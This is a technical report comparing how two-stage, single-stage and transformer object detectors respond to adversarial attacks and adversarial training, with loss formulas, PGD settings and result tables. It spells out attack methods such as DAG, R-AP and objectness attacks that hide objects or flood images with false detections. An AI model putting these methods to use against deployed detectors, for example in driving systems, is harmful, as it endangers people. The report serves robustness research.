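# Adversarial training of two-stage, single-stage and transformer object detectors compared

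## How do the three kinds of detector work, and what does adversarial training do to them?

Object detection means finding every object of interest in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. Unlike an image classifier, which gives the whole image one label, a detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, box coordinates and a score between 0 and 1. The length of the list depends on the scene. Autonomous driving and video surveillance both rely on object detection.

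Modern object detectors are neural networks and share a weakness with neural classifiers. An attacker who can compute the network's gradients can change every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice and make the detector report almost no objects or mostly wrong ones. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by an attack, with the correct boxes and labels attached. Researchers first developed it for classifiers. Zhang and Wang (2019) extended it to detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*. They called this an initial attempt and worked only with single-stage detectors, which predict all boxes in one pass. Two-stage and transformer detectors are also widely used, and they process images differently enough that the defence might not work for them unchanged.

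### One street image, three pipelines

A street photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, shows three cars and one pedestrian. Every detector discussed here first passes it through a backbone, a feature-extracting network usually pre-trained on image classification. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a common choice. The backbone turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. This report calls everything after the backbone the detection head, and the designs differ in this part.

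*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a two-stage detector of the same name, which proposes regions and then classifies them. Its feature map for the street photograph has about 60 by 40 cells. At each cell, a small region proposal network (RPN) places nine anchors, which are predefined boxes in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. The RPN gives each anchor an objectness score, an estimate of whether it contains any object, and four numbers that adjust its position and size. Many of the adjusted boxes surround the same car, so a thinning step reduces the total to about 2,000. At test time, Ren and colleagues typically passed only the best 300 to the second stage. That stage takes the features under each proposal, scores them for every class and for background, and refines the box again. A last thinning step should leave four boxes, three marked "car"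 and one marked "pedestrian".

Single-stage detectors skip the proposals. The detector in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) shrinks the image to 300 by 300 pixels and makes predictions from six feature maps of decreasing resolution, using the fine maps for small objects and the coarse maps for large ones. Each cell in these maps has four or six anchors, which Liu and colleagues call default boxes. The standard version has 8,732 anchors per image (*Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection*, 2018). The network predicts class scores and four box offsets directly for each anchor, and thinning is again the final step.

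*YOLOv3* (2018) follows the same plan but also gives each box an objectness score, separate from its class scores. The network predicts three boxes per cell at each of three scales. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) counts 120,960 boxes for an image of 1024 by 1920 pixels, nearly all of which should be scored as containing no object.

FCOS, also single-stage, uses no anchors and predicts a box directly from each location on the feature maps. *LipSSD* (2026) describes it as using a pyramid of five maps, whose cells are 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart. This gives roughly 12,600 locations for the street photograph. For each location, FCOS predicts class scores, a box and a "centre-ness" value, which estimates whether the location is near the middle of an object.

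DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), replaces all this with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. An ordinary convolutional backbone first produces output 32 times coarser than the image, so the street photograph becomes about 600 cells. An encoder mixes information between all pairs of cells. A decoder then turns each of a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, into one prediction, which is either a class with a box or "no object". There are many more queries than objects in a normal picture. Images in COCO, the standard detection benchmark, contain seven objects on average and at most 63. For the street photograph, four queries should return boxes and the rest "no object".

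DETR needs neither anchors nor a separate step to remove duplicate predictions. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains that the network can learn to remove duplicates itself because its queries exchange information through attention and the training loss allows only one prediction per object.

### Overlap, suppression and average precision

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Suppose a car's true box is 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 40 pixels to the right, shares 16,000 square pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 24,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 20 pixels the IoU is 0.82, and with a shift of 80 pixels it is 0.43.

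Faster R-CNN, SSD, YOLOv3 and FCOS all need non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove overlapping boxes. Suppose three "car" boxes score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. NMS keeps the 0.92 box and deletes every other box whose overlap with it, measured as intersection over union (IoU), exceeds a set threshold, say 0.5. If the 0.85 box has an IoU of 0.8 with the top box and the 0.60 box has an IoU of 0.3, NMS deletes the first and keeps the second, which may be another car or a false alarm. The result depends on both scores and positions, which Zhang and Wang saw as one reason why an attack on either can spoil the final list.

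Benchmarks compare detectors by average precision (AP), and AP depends on how much overlap counts as a hit. Sort the detector's "car" boxes by score and suppose there are three:

- score 0.95, IoU 0.82 with the first car
- score 0.80, on a billboard
- score 0.70, IoU 0.67 with the second car

AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50. After the first correct box, the detector has found one of the three cars with a precision of 1. After the second, it has found two cars, and two of its three boxes are correct, so precision is 0.67. The third car has no box and contributes 0. The average over the three cars is (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56, which papers would report as 56. AP75 requires an IoU of at least 0.75, so the second correct box, with an IoU of 0.67, now counts as an error and the value falls to 33. Real benchmarks pool the boxes from all test images before sorting,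 smooth the precision curve slightly and average over classes. COCO's main metric, AP, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

### The loss and its targets

Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is. For detectors that number is a sum:

L_det = L_cls + L_box (+ L_obj, where the detector has an objectness score)

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the three terms, each with a weight, as the typical training objective. The class term L_cls is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, so a car with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a car with probability 0.1 contributes 2.30. The box term L_box grows with the error in the coordinates. A common form, smooth L1, is 0.5z² when the error z is smaller than 1 and |z| − 0.5 when it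 is larger, which keeps one very inaccurate box from dominating the loss. DETR combines the plain absolute error with a term for overlap, because a ten-pixel error matters much less for a bus than for a distant pedestrian.

The objectness term L_obj penalizes errors in predicting whether a box contains an object. YOLOv3 applies it to every box. Faster R-CNN applies it in the RPN, which also has a box loss, so the complete detector has two pairs of loss terms, one for each stage. SSD has no objectness term and treats background as an additional class, as DETR does with its "no object" class.

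Computing these loss terms requires a rule, called the target assignment, for which prediction should match which object. For example, suppose three anchors overlap the first car by 0.75, 0.45 and 0.10 and overlap nothing else. Under the rule that Ren and colleagues set for the RPN, an anchor above 0.7 has the target "object" and is also trained to fit the car's box. An anchor below 0.3 has the target "background", and the anchor in between contributes nothing to the loss. SSD and YOLOv3 use their own overlap rules, the second stage of Faster R-CNN trains on a sample of the proposals, and DETR pairs each object with exactly one query. Carion and colleagues note that their pairing plays the same role as the older overlap rules, except that it doesn't allow duplicates.

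### How an attack changes the image

Researchers limit how much an attack can alter an image, because an attacker who could change it without limit would defeat any detector. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, in units of 1/255. With ε = 4, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attack may change each of the street photograph's 1.8 million values by up to ε.

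Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend that budget. It starts from a perturbation δ, zero or random, and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It gives the direction in which a small change to each value raises the loss. At each step, the attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction, then limits the total change to the budget ε. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a red value of 120 whose gradient stays positive rises by 1 per step until it reaches 124, and stays there.

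The attack's step size, α, affects how much damage it does. With α = ε and a start from zero, a pixel change can only be −4, 0 or 4. Li, Chen and Hu tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025). They found that ε/4 did the most damage, and they run 20 steps at that size. Earlier work on robust detectors had tested only with α = ε or with a single step, which Li and colleagues consider mild.

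To examine how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on individual images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for classifiers, but the experiment does not cover detectors, whose loss has several terms and depends on target assignment.

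Because the loss is a sum, the attacker can choose what to raise. Three versions recur in the literature, and in all of them the attacker knows the complete network:

- The classification attack (A_cls) raises the class term only.
- The regression attack (A_reg) raises the box term only.
- The combined attack (A_cwa) raises both, with weights that depend on how often each class occurs in the image.

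The weighting comes from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021). Without it, the three cars in the street photograph would outweigh the one pedestrian in the loss, and the attack might not target the pedestrian. Weighting each car by one third gives the two classes equal total weight. According to the same paper, the class loss and box loss can also become unbalanced, because neither has an upper limit and one can grow until the other has little effect.

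The effects of the three attacks overlap. Zhang and Wang attacked a standard detector with one step at a budget of 8 and measured the raw predictions before NMS. The classification attack also made the boxes worse, and the regression attack also made the labels worse, because both parts of the head use the same backbone features. But the two losses' gradients only partly agreed in direction and size, so they can partly cancel when an attack targets both losses at once.

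### How a detector fails

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, sort attacks by their effect on the detector's output, and Nguyen and colleagues use much the same scheme. In the street photograph, an attack may make the detector miss the pedestrian, report a car on empty asphalt, label a real car as a bus, or keep the label but shift the box. In the example above, a shift of 80 pixels is enough to fail AP50, and the shifted box then counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed car. Many attacks aim at no particular outcome and produce a mixture of these errors.

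A classification attack can make a detector both miss objects and report objects that aren't there. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes the class loss as two sums, one over predictions whose target is an object and one over predictions whose target is background. The attack can therefore raise the loss by lowering the score for "car" where there is a car, or the score for "background" where there is only road. Li and colleagues broke down the errors under A_cls for a two-stage, a single-stage and a DETR-style detector. In all three, the attack mainly added missed objects and background mistaken for objects, rather than confusion between classes, which is the typical failure of an attacked classifier.

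NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes, can also be exploited to produce false detections. Winter and colleagues describe the Daedalus attack, which shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap. NMS then finds no duplicates to delete, and the image fills with false detections. DETR has no NMS, so it can't be exploited in this way.

### What one training step does

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two opposed parts. For a detector it reads:

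min over θ of the average over images of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L_det(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ denotes the network's weights, f_θ the detector, x an image, and y its true boxes and labels. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases the current detector's loss, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation.

Adversarial training adds a few PGD updates to each step of ordinary training. The program takes a batch of images and applies these updates to the pixels while holding the detector's weights fixed. It then runs the detector on the altered images, computes the loss against the original, correct boxes and labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Because this changes the detector slightly, the program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

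Zhang and Wang modified adversarial training because the gradients of the class loss and the box loss conflict. From a random starting point, they computed a single-step attack on each loss, then trained on whichever image gave the higher total loss. Their method reduces to ordinary adversarial training of a classifier if the image has one label and one box that fills the frame.

Computing time is the main practical obstacle, since ten PGD steps mean ten extra passes through the network for each weight update. Li and colleagues therefore used free adversarial training, which replays each batch four times and computes two gradients in every pass, one to update the weights and one to update the perturbation. They tested this method on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark of 20 classes, at ε = 8. It reached an AP50 of 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under the classification attack,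 while full training with ten PGD steps reached 68.9 and 32.4 and took about ten times as long. The faster method seems to lose little accuracy, at least for this detector and with the backbone they used, which had already gone through adversarial training on image classification.

### Where undefended detectors start

The same study measured standard detectors with no defence. For the DETR family, Li and colleagues chose DN-DETR. According to *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021), this variant uses denoising to make the pairing of queries and objects more stable during training. It also learns faster than the original DETR. All three COCO detectors in the table have a ResNet-50 backbone, and every attack runs for 20 steps.

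| Detector | Benchmark | ε | Clean AP50 | Classification attack | Regression attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO | 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO | 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SSD | PASCAL VOC | 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

On clean COCO images the three designs score within 1.3 points of each other, which makes them convenient to compare. Under the classification attack, their scores are too low for a meaningful comparison. FCOS's score of 1.4 does not indicate robustness, since a detector at that level is as useless as one at 0.1. The regression attack separates the designs somewhat more, and Faster R-CNN performs worst on both benchmarks. Still, a score of 6.4 is a tenth of what DN-DETR scores on clean images.

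Adversarial training makes the detectors considerably more robust but lowers their accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones on PASCAL VOC, using the full detection loss to generate the training attacks. This raised AP50 under the classification attack from 1.3 to 20.7 for SSD and from 0.1 to 19.0 for Faster R-CNN. Clean AP50 fell by more than 20 points for both, to 54.8 for SSD and 58.5 for Faster R-CNN. SSD worked at 300 by 300 pixels and Faster R-CNN at 1000 by 600, and their training schedules also differed, so these similar results do not settle whether the design matters.

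An attack on a detector may change the training targets as well as the predictions, depending on the detector's design. During a 20-step PGD attack on a classifier, the label "car" stays the same. A detector's true boxes also stay fixed, but the assignment of predictions to those boxes may not. SSD's default boxes don't depend on the pixels, so their overlap with a car never changes. Faster R-CNN's proposals are outputs of the network, so they drift as the attack proceeds. DETR matches queries to objects using the predicted classes and boxes, so a query that had the car as its target at one step may have "no object" at the next. An attack on Faster R-CNN or DETR could therefore raise the loss by changing the assignment as well as by making the predictions worse, and the weights would then train against targets that already depend on the attack.

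## Where can a region-proposal detector be attacked, and what can training repair?

Faster R-CNN's second stage processes only the boxes its first stage proposes. An attacker can therefore corrupt the proposals, or leave them intact and corrupt the classification that follows. The choice matters for adversarial training because the two stages learn from different loss terms.

### From anchor to final box

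One car in the street photograph is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The anchors have areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels, and each area comes in square, wide and tall versions. The smallest wide anchor measures about 181 by 91 pixels. When centred on the car, it has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box, so its training target is "object".

Ren and colleagues define the RPN's four adjustments as offsets relative to the anchor:

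t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a,  t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a

t_w = log(w / w_a),  t_h = log(h / h_a)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the predicted box's centre, w and h are its width and height, and the subscript a marks the anchor's values. The centred anchor needs t_x = t_y = 0 and t_w = t_h = 0.10 to fit the car exactly. An error of 0.33 in t_x moves the box 60 pixels sideways.

NMS with a threshold of 0.7 then removes overlapping proposals, and the 300 highest-scoring ones that remain go to the second stage. Only the order of the object scores matters, so lowering them all by the same amount would change nothing. An attacker who wants to hide the car therefore has to push every good box for it below 300 others.

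Region pooling resamples the backbone features inside each remaining proposal to a fixed size. The second stage then classifies the proposal and refines its box.

### Four loss terms

The losses of the two stages add up to:

L = L_obj + λ · L_prop + L_cls + L_box

| Term | Stage | Target | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_obj | RPN | object or background, for each sampled anchor | good boxes fall in the ranking, or background boxes rise |
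| L_prop | RPN | offsets from anchor to true box | proposals miss the object |
| L_cls | second | class or background, for each sampled proposal | wrong label, missed object or false alarm |
| L_box | second | offsets from proposal to true box | final box in the wrong place |

Both box terms apply only where the target is an object. In the RPN, Ren and colleagues divide the object loss by the 256 sampled anchors and the box loss by about 2,400 anchor positions. With λ = 10, the two losses have roughly equal weight, and an attack on the full loss uses the same weighting.

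A regression attack on this detector can raise L_prop, L_box or both. A classification attack always raises L_cls and may also raise L_obj. Two attacks with the same name may therefore affect the proposals differently.

### Changing the class of the proposals

The earliest of the major attacks on Faster R-CNN targets the second stage's class scores. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, called it Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It starts from the proposals on the clean image and keeps those that overlap an object by more than 0.1 and give its class a score above 0.1. It then assigns each class a random wrong one, so that every "car" proposal might have "sheep" as its goal. Each step lowers

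Σ [ f_correct − f_wrong ]

where f is a class score before conversion to a probability. The sum covers only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly. No pixel value changes by more than 0.5 in a step, and the attack ends when no correct proposal remains or after 150 steps.

Xie and colleagues found that attacking the RPN's usual 300 or so proposals was not enough, because the perturbation also changed the RPN's output and the second stage could still classify the new proposals correctly. They therefore raised the NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals per image. Almost any box the RPN might produce on the altered image was then within a few pixels of one already attacked. The attack grew stronger as they added proposals.

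On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, DAG reduced the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.1 to 5.9, taking about 41 steps on average. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, AP50 stayed at 68.7, so the damage comes almost entirely from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

They also tested the perturbations on networks other than the one used to compute them. In one of these tests, the VGG-16 detector scored 68.9 before the attack. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone reduced this only to 66.6, while perturbations from a VGG-16 network that labels every pixel instead of detecting objects reduced it to 56.3. For these two networks at least, sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing the detector design.

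### Attacking the proposals themselves

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, left the second stage out of the attack altogether. Their reasoning was that many detectors contain an RPN, so an attack on it should work against all of them. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP) considers every proposal that overlaps an object by more than 0.1 and has an object score s above 0.4. It minimizes the sum of two losses over these proposals:

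L_label = Σ log(s)

L_shape = Σ [ (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)² ]

Lowering L_label lowers the object scores, which raises the RPN's L_obj. Lowering L_shape pushes the four predicted offsets towards a false value τ, which raises L_prop. The attack runs for at most 210 steps and stops early if distortion pushes the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

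Li, Tian and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images. For each backbone in the table, they computed the perturbation on that detector's own RPN.

| Faster R-CNN backbone | Clean AP50 | AP50 under R-AP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 |
| MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 |

Random noise lowered the score by less than one point. An attack with no second-stage term can therefore ruin the final output. Lost proposals may not be the whole reason, because both stages use the same backbone features, and a perturbation that disrupts the RPN probably also damages the features the second stage uses for classification.

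The published settings also suggest that R-AP mostly moves proposals and does little to lower their scores. The false offset τ is 100,000, a value no real box could reach, so for an ordinary proposal the slope of the shape loss with respect to one offset is about 200,000. The slope of the label loss with respect to the score is at most 2.5, since s is above 0.4. Unless the code rescales the two terms, almost all of the combined gradient comes from the shape loss. In that case, the figures in the table measure the effect of displacing boxes and are little evidence of how well lowering the scores would work alone.

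Attacks transferred only partly from one proposal-based detector to another. The perturbation computed on the VGG-16 detector lowered the ResNet-50 detector's score from 59.5 to 47.9, a much smaller drop than the ResNet-50 detector's own perturbation caused. The sum of the perturbations from all five backbones lowered the score of R-FCN, a different two-stage detector, from 60.1 to 47.0.

### What later attacks added

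*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes an RPN loss that also pushes object scores towards "background" and shifts the boxes, but it multiplies each box's shift term by that box's object score, so the attack concentrates on boxes that would otherwise reach the second stage. The goal was a pattern that works on real objects, such as clothing.

More recent attacks depend less on the RPN. Winter and colleagues measured the effects of three on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. CAA and EBAD are designed to change object labels, while OSFD distorts the network's internal features without targeting a particular kind of error. To separate location errors from classification errors, they calculated two scores. The location score is AP50 with all classes merged into one, and the classification score is the share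 of true objects that receive a well-placed box with the correct class. The table gives the drop in each score as a percentage of its clean value.

| Attack | Loss in AP50 | Loss in location score | Loss in classification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 67.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| CAA | 95.7 | 59.7 | 80.7 |
| OSFD | 95.7 | 97.5 | 72.9 |

CAA and OSFD cause the same loss in AP50 in different ways. Under EBAD, the detector still finds most objects but gives many of them the wrong class, much as DAG is designed to do. Under OSFD, the location score falls to about 2, yet about 24 percent of the true objects still have a well-placed, correctly labelled box. False detections with higher scores must account for much of the drop. Lost proposals can't explain that part, so a defence that only kept good proposals in the ranking would not repair it.

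The three attacks use different limits on how far they may change the image, so the rows do not rank them by strength.

### Does a second stage give a second chance?

Two-stage detectors could plausibly be naturally robust, because they examine each candidate region twice and the second stage might correct the first stage's mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) at first had a related expectation, that the search for boxes and the resampling of features would probably disrupt an adversarial pattern. They based this partly on altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier in earlier work but did not fool Faster R-CNN.

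Their own attack showed that this protection was weak, because small changes to a single image were enough to fool the detector. Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign when the changes covered the whole image, and detected it but classified it as a vase when the changes were confined to the sign. Only a pattern meant to work from many distances and angles needed large changes.

An earlier experiment by Ren and colleagues on clean images shows what the second stage can correct. They trained a second stage on proposals from an older method, froze it, and tested it on PASCAL VOC 2007 with RPN proposals of varying quality.

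| Proposals given to the second stage | Number | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| RPN proposals, ranked by score | 100 | 55.1 |
| RPN proposals, ranked by score | 300 | 56.8 |
| RPN proposals, chosen at random | 100 | 44.6 |
| RPN proposals, chosen at random | 300 | 51.4 |
| RPN proposals, chosen at random | 1,000 | 55.8 |
| Anchors without the RPN's offsets | 300 | 52.1 |
| Anchors without the RPN's offsets | 1,000 | 51.3 |

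Removing the RPN's offsets left the second stage with only coarse anchors, but accuracy fell by less than five points, so the second stage can evidently refine a poor box. Removing the scores reduced accuracy much more when the RPN passed on only 100 boxes, and passing on 1,000 restored nearly all of it. The second stage could still recognize the objects, but 100 random boxes often included none that covered them.

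This supports half of the argument. A proposal that is 40 pixels off still contains most of the car, and the second stage can move it back. A proposal 250 pixels to the side contains only road, and an object with no proposal gives the second stage nothing to correct. Random selection is also much less damaging than an attack, which can lower the ranking of exactly the boxes that cover the car. Passing on more proposals would probably help less against such an attack than it did here.

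A second stage helps most when its errors are independent of the first stage's, but in Faster R-CNN both stages depend on the same features. An attacker with access to the whole network can also include both stages in the attack's loss.

Measurements on undefended detectors show no consistent benefit from the second stage. Faster R-CNN had the lowest AP50 of the three COCO detectors under the regression attack in the previous section. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, EBAD fitted to each detector reduced AP50 by 67.1 percent for Faster R-CNN and 74.5 percent for the single-stage YOLOv3. OSFD reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 more, by 95.7 percent compared with 91.3 percent for YOLOv3. The two detectors have different backbones, so even a consistent gap would not have isolated the effect of the second stage.

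Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack. They say this is because each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller area of the image than in YOLOv4, so a local disturbance spreads less. This smaller area has little to do with examining a region twice. It may help against a patch that covers one part of the image, but it offers no obvious protection when the attacker can change every pixel.

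### What this means for adversarial training

The inner attack of adversarial training is fairly simple for the RPN. Its anchors are fixed, like SSD's default boxes, so its targets stay the same throughout the attack.

An attack can change the second stage's targets by moving the proposals. In their COCO experiments, Ren and colleagues treat a proposal as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.5. Suppose an attack has shifted a proposal 60 pixels from the car, so that its IoU is 0.54 and its target is "car". Shifting it another 10 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.48 and changes the target to "background". The proposal then no longer contributes to L_box, and the second stage lowers L_cls by classifying it as background. The second stage's loss may therefore fall even though the detector gets worse at finding the car, so an attack that maximizes the total loss could stop short of the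 most harmful perturbation.

The weight update is also limited if no proposal covers the pedestrian any more, because the second stage then gets no example of a pedestrian from that image. Only the RPN's two loss terms can teach the network to propose the pedestrian again. They may do this well, since they also adjust the backbone that both stages use. Training only the second stage's layers could not repair a missing proposal.

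In the faster of their training schemes, Ren and colleagues treat the proposals as fixed boxes when they compute the second stage's gradient. This takes 25 to 50 percent less time than training the stages alternately, with similar clean accuracy. An attack that uses the same code also lacks the part of the gradient that shows how moving a proposal would change the second stage's loss. A pooling layer that is differentiable in the box coordinates would restore that part. NMS and the cut-off after the best proposals would remain a problem because each either keeps a box or deletes it, so a small change in score usually has no effect but occasionally replaces one box with another.

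Random sampling of anchors adds noise to the attack's gradient. During training, Ren and colleagues ignore all anchors that cross the image border, which leaves about 6,000, and sample 256 of them. At most half may be positive, and negatives fill the rest of the sample. If the street photograph has 20 positive anchors, the sample contains all 20 and 236, or 4 percent, of the roughly 6,000 negatives. The part of the gradient that hides objects therefore uses the same anchors at every step, while the part that creates false proposals uses a new random sample. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so where the gradient is weak, a pixel's value may rise in one step and fall in the next. DAG and R-AP avoid this by summing over all proposals that meet their criteria.

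These difficulties all follow from the design, but only some have been measured. Xie and colleagues' experience with 300 and 3,000 proposals shows that an attack can fail if it doesn't account for proposals moving, but not how much robustness a detector loses when it is trained with such an attack. Adversarial training can still help, as Faster R-CNN's gains on PASCAL VOC in the previous section show.

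Defences for Faster R-CNN need careful testing. Li, Chen and Hu concluded in their backbone study that earlier defences for detectors had given a false sense of security. A test that repeats the training attack, with the same sampling and the same missing gradients, could do the same. A stricter test would include all anchors and a dense set of proposals, as DAG does.

Neither DAG nor R-AP came with a defence. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on images from complete attacks, which does not separate the effects of training on the two stages. One could do so by training three copies of the detector, one with an inner attack on the RPN's two loss terms, one with an attack on the second stage's two, and one with an attack on all four. Testing each copy with proposals from the clean image and features from the attacked one, and then the reverse, would show whether training had repaired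 the proposals or the classification.

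## How do anchors and objectness scores affect the training of SSD and YOLO?

SSD and YOLO don't shortlist proposals, so every box with a high enough score goes straight to NMS. An attacker can therefore create false detections almost anywhere in the image, as well as hide the few objects it contains. Whether an attack on the training loss mostly creates false detections or mostly hides objects depends on how that loss treats background boxes, which differs between SSD and YOLO.

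### Thousands of boxes, four objects

At SSD's input size of 300 by 300 pixels, the car in the street photograph measures 60 by 50. A square default box 60 pixels wide and centred on the car has an IoU of 0.83 with it. SSD matches a default box to an object if their IoU is above 0.5, so this box's target is "car". A default box of the same size, 16 pixels to the right and 16 pixels down, has an IoU of 0.35 and the target "background". Both targets stay the same throughout an attack.

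Almost all of SSD's 8,732 boxes have the target "background". If 20 boxes match an object, the other 8,712 would dominate the loss, so SSD uses hard-negative mining. At each step, it sorts the background boxes by their class loss and keeps only those with the highest loss, at most three for every matched box. In this example, 60 background boxes enter the loss.

The program repeats this sorting whenever the image changes, so the attack's gradient always comes from the background boxes that the detector is closest to mistaking for objects. When a box enters the worst 60, it replaces one with the same loss at that moment, so the total loss doesn't jump. This suits PGD better than the abrupt cut-off in Faster R-CNN. But most of the background contributes nothing to the gradient, so training on attacks that use SSD's own loss may prepare the detector poorly for attacks that try to fill the whole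 image with false detections.

YOLOv3 deals with the same imbalance through its objectness score. For a 416×416-pixel image, it predicts three boxes per cell on 52×52, 26×26 and 13×13 grids, or 10,647 boxes in total. The best-fitting anchor for each object has an objectness target of 1, and nearly every other box has a target of 0. A box's final score for "car" is its objectness multiplied by its class probability, so an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95 give a score of 0.86. If an attack lowers the objectness to 0.1, the score cannot exceed 0.1, whatever the class probability.

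Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, studied YOLOv4, a later version. Its objectness loss has two parts:

L_obj = −Σ_object log(o) − λ · Σ_background log(1 − o)

Here o is a box's objectness. The first sum covers the boxes that contain an object, and the second covers the background boxes. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the second sum, but every background box still contributes to it.

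FCOS has fixed targets without anchors. A location is trained on the car if it lies inside the car's true box and the distances to the box's edges suit that level of the feature pyramid. Its centre-ness target also comes from the true box alone. For a location whose distances to the four edges are l, r, t and b, the target is

√( min(l, r) / max(l, r) · min(t, b) / max(t, b) )

In the original photograph, a location 40 pixels to the right of the car's centre has a centre-ness target of 0.65. FCOS multiplies the class score by the predicted centre-ness before NMS, so an attack can lower a good box's rank by reducing either number.

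Newer versions of YOLO, such as YOLOv8, also do not use anchors, but their training targets depend on the model's current predictions. For each object, YOLOv8 ranks the locations inside the true box by a combination of class score and predicted overlap, and trains the highest-ranked ones to detect that object. It has no separate objectness score. If an attack ruins the predicted box at one location, YOLOv8 may select another location whose box is still good, and the loss then understates the damage. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the assignment from the clean image, but an adversarial training program that reuses the normal loss recomputes the assignment on the attacked image.

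### Hiding objects and flooding the image

An attack can raise YOLO's objectness loss by lowering the scores of real objects or by raising those of background boxes. Raising background scores can add more to the loss because there are far more background boxes. Suppose the four objects in the street photograph start with an objectness of 0.9 and the 10,643 background boxes start at 0.01. Lowering all four objects to 0.01 adds about 18 to the loss. Raising the background boxes to only 0.1 adds about 1,000 before multiplying by the factor λ. Hiding the objects would add more only if λ were below roughly 0.02.

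Choi and Tian's example images fit this calculation. Their objectness attack produced far more false detections than attacks on the class or box loss did. An attacker who wants the cars to disappear can instead lower the objectness score everywhere.

They also measured how much each attack, run for ten PGD steps, reduced the AP50 of an undefended YOLOv4. KITTI is a driving dataset with three classes, and COCO_traffic is a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes. Without an attack, the model's AP50 was 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on COCO_traffic.

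| Loss attacked | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | COCO_traffic, ε = 4 | COCO_traffic, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −4.1 | −10.7 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Class | −2.6 | −9.6 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Objectness | −51.7 | −55.8 | −43.9 | −47.1 |
| All three | −51.5 | −55.5 | −43.8 | −46.9 |

The classification attack does little to YOLOv4 because its class loss covers only boxes that contain an object. The attack can make the detector confuse a car with a cyclist, but it does not directly lower the car's objectness or raise that of empty road. SSD's class loss also covers background, so the same attack can make SSD miss a car or detect one on empty road, and it reduces an undefended SSD's AP50 to about 1. The classification attack is therefore a much weaker test for YOLO than for SSD, and testing YOLOv4 with only the class and box attacks could make an undefended detector look robust.

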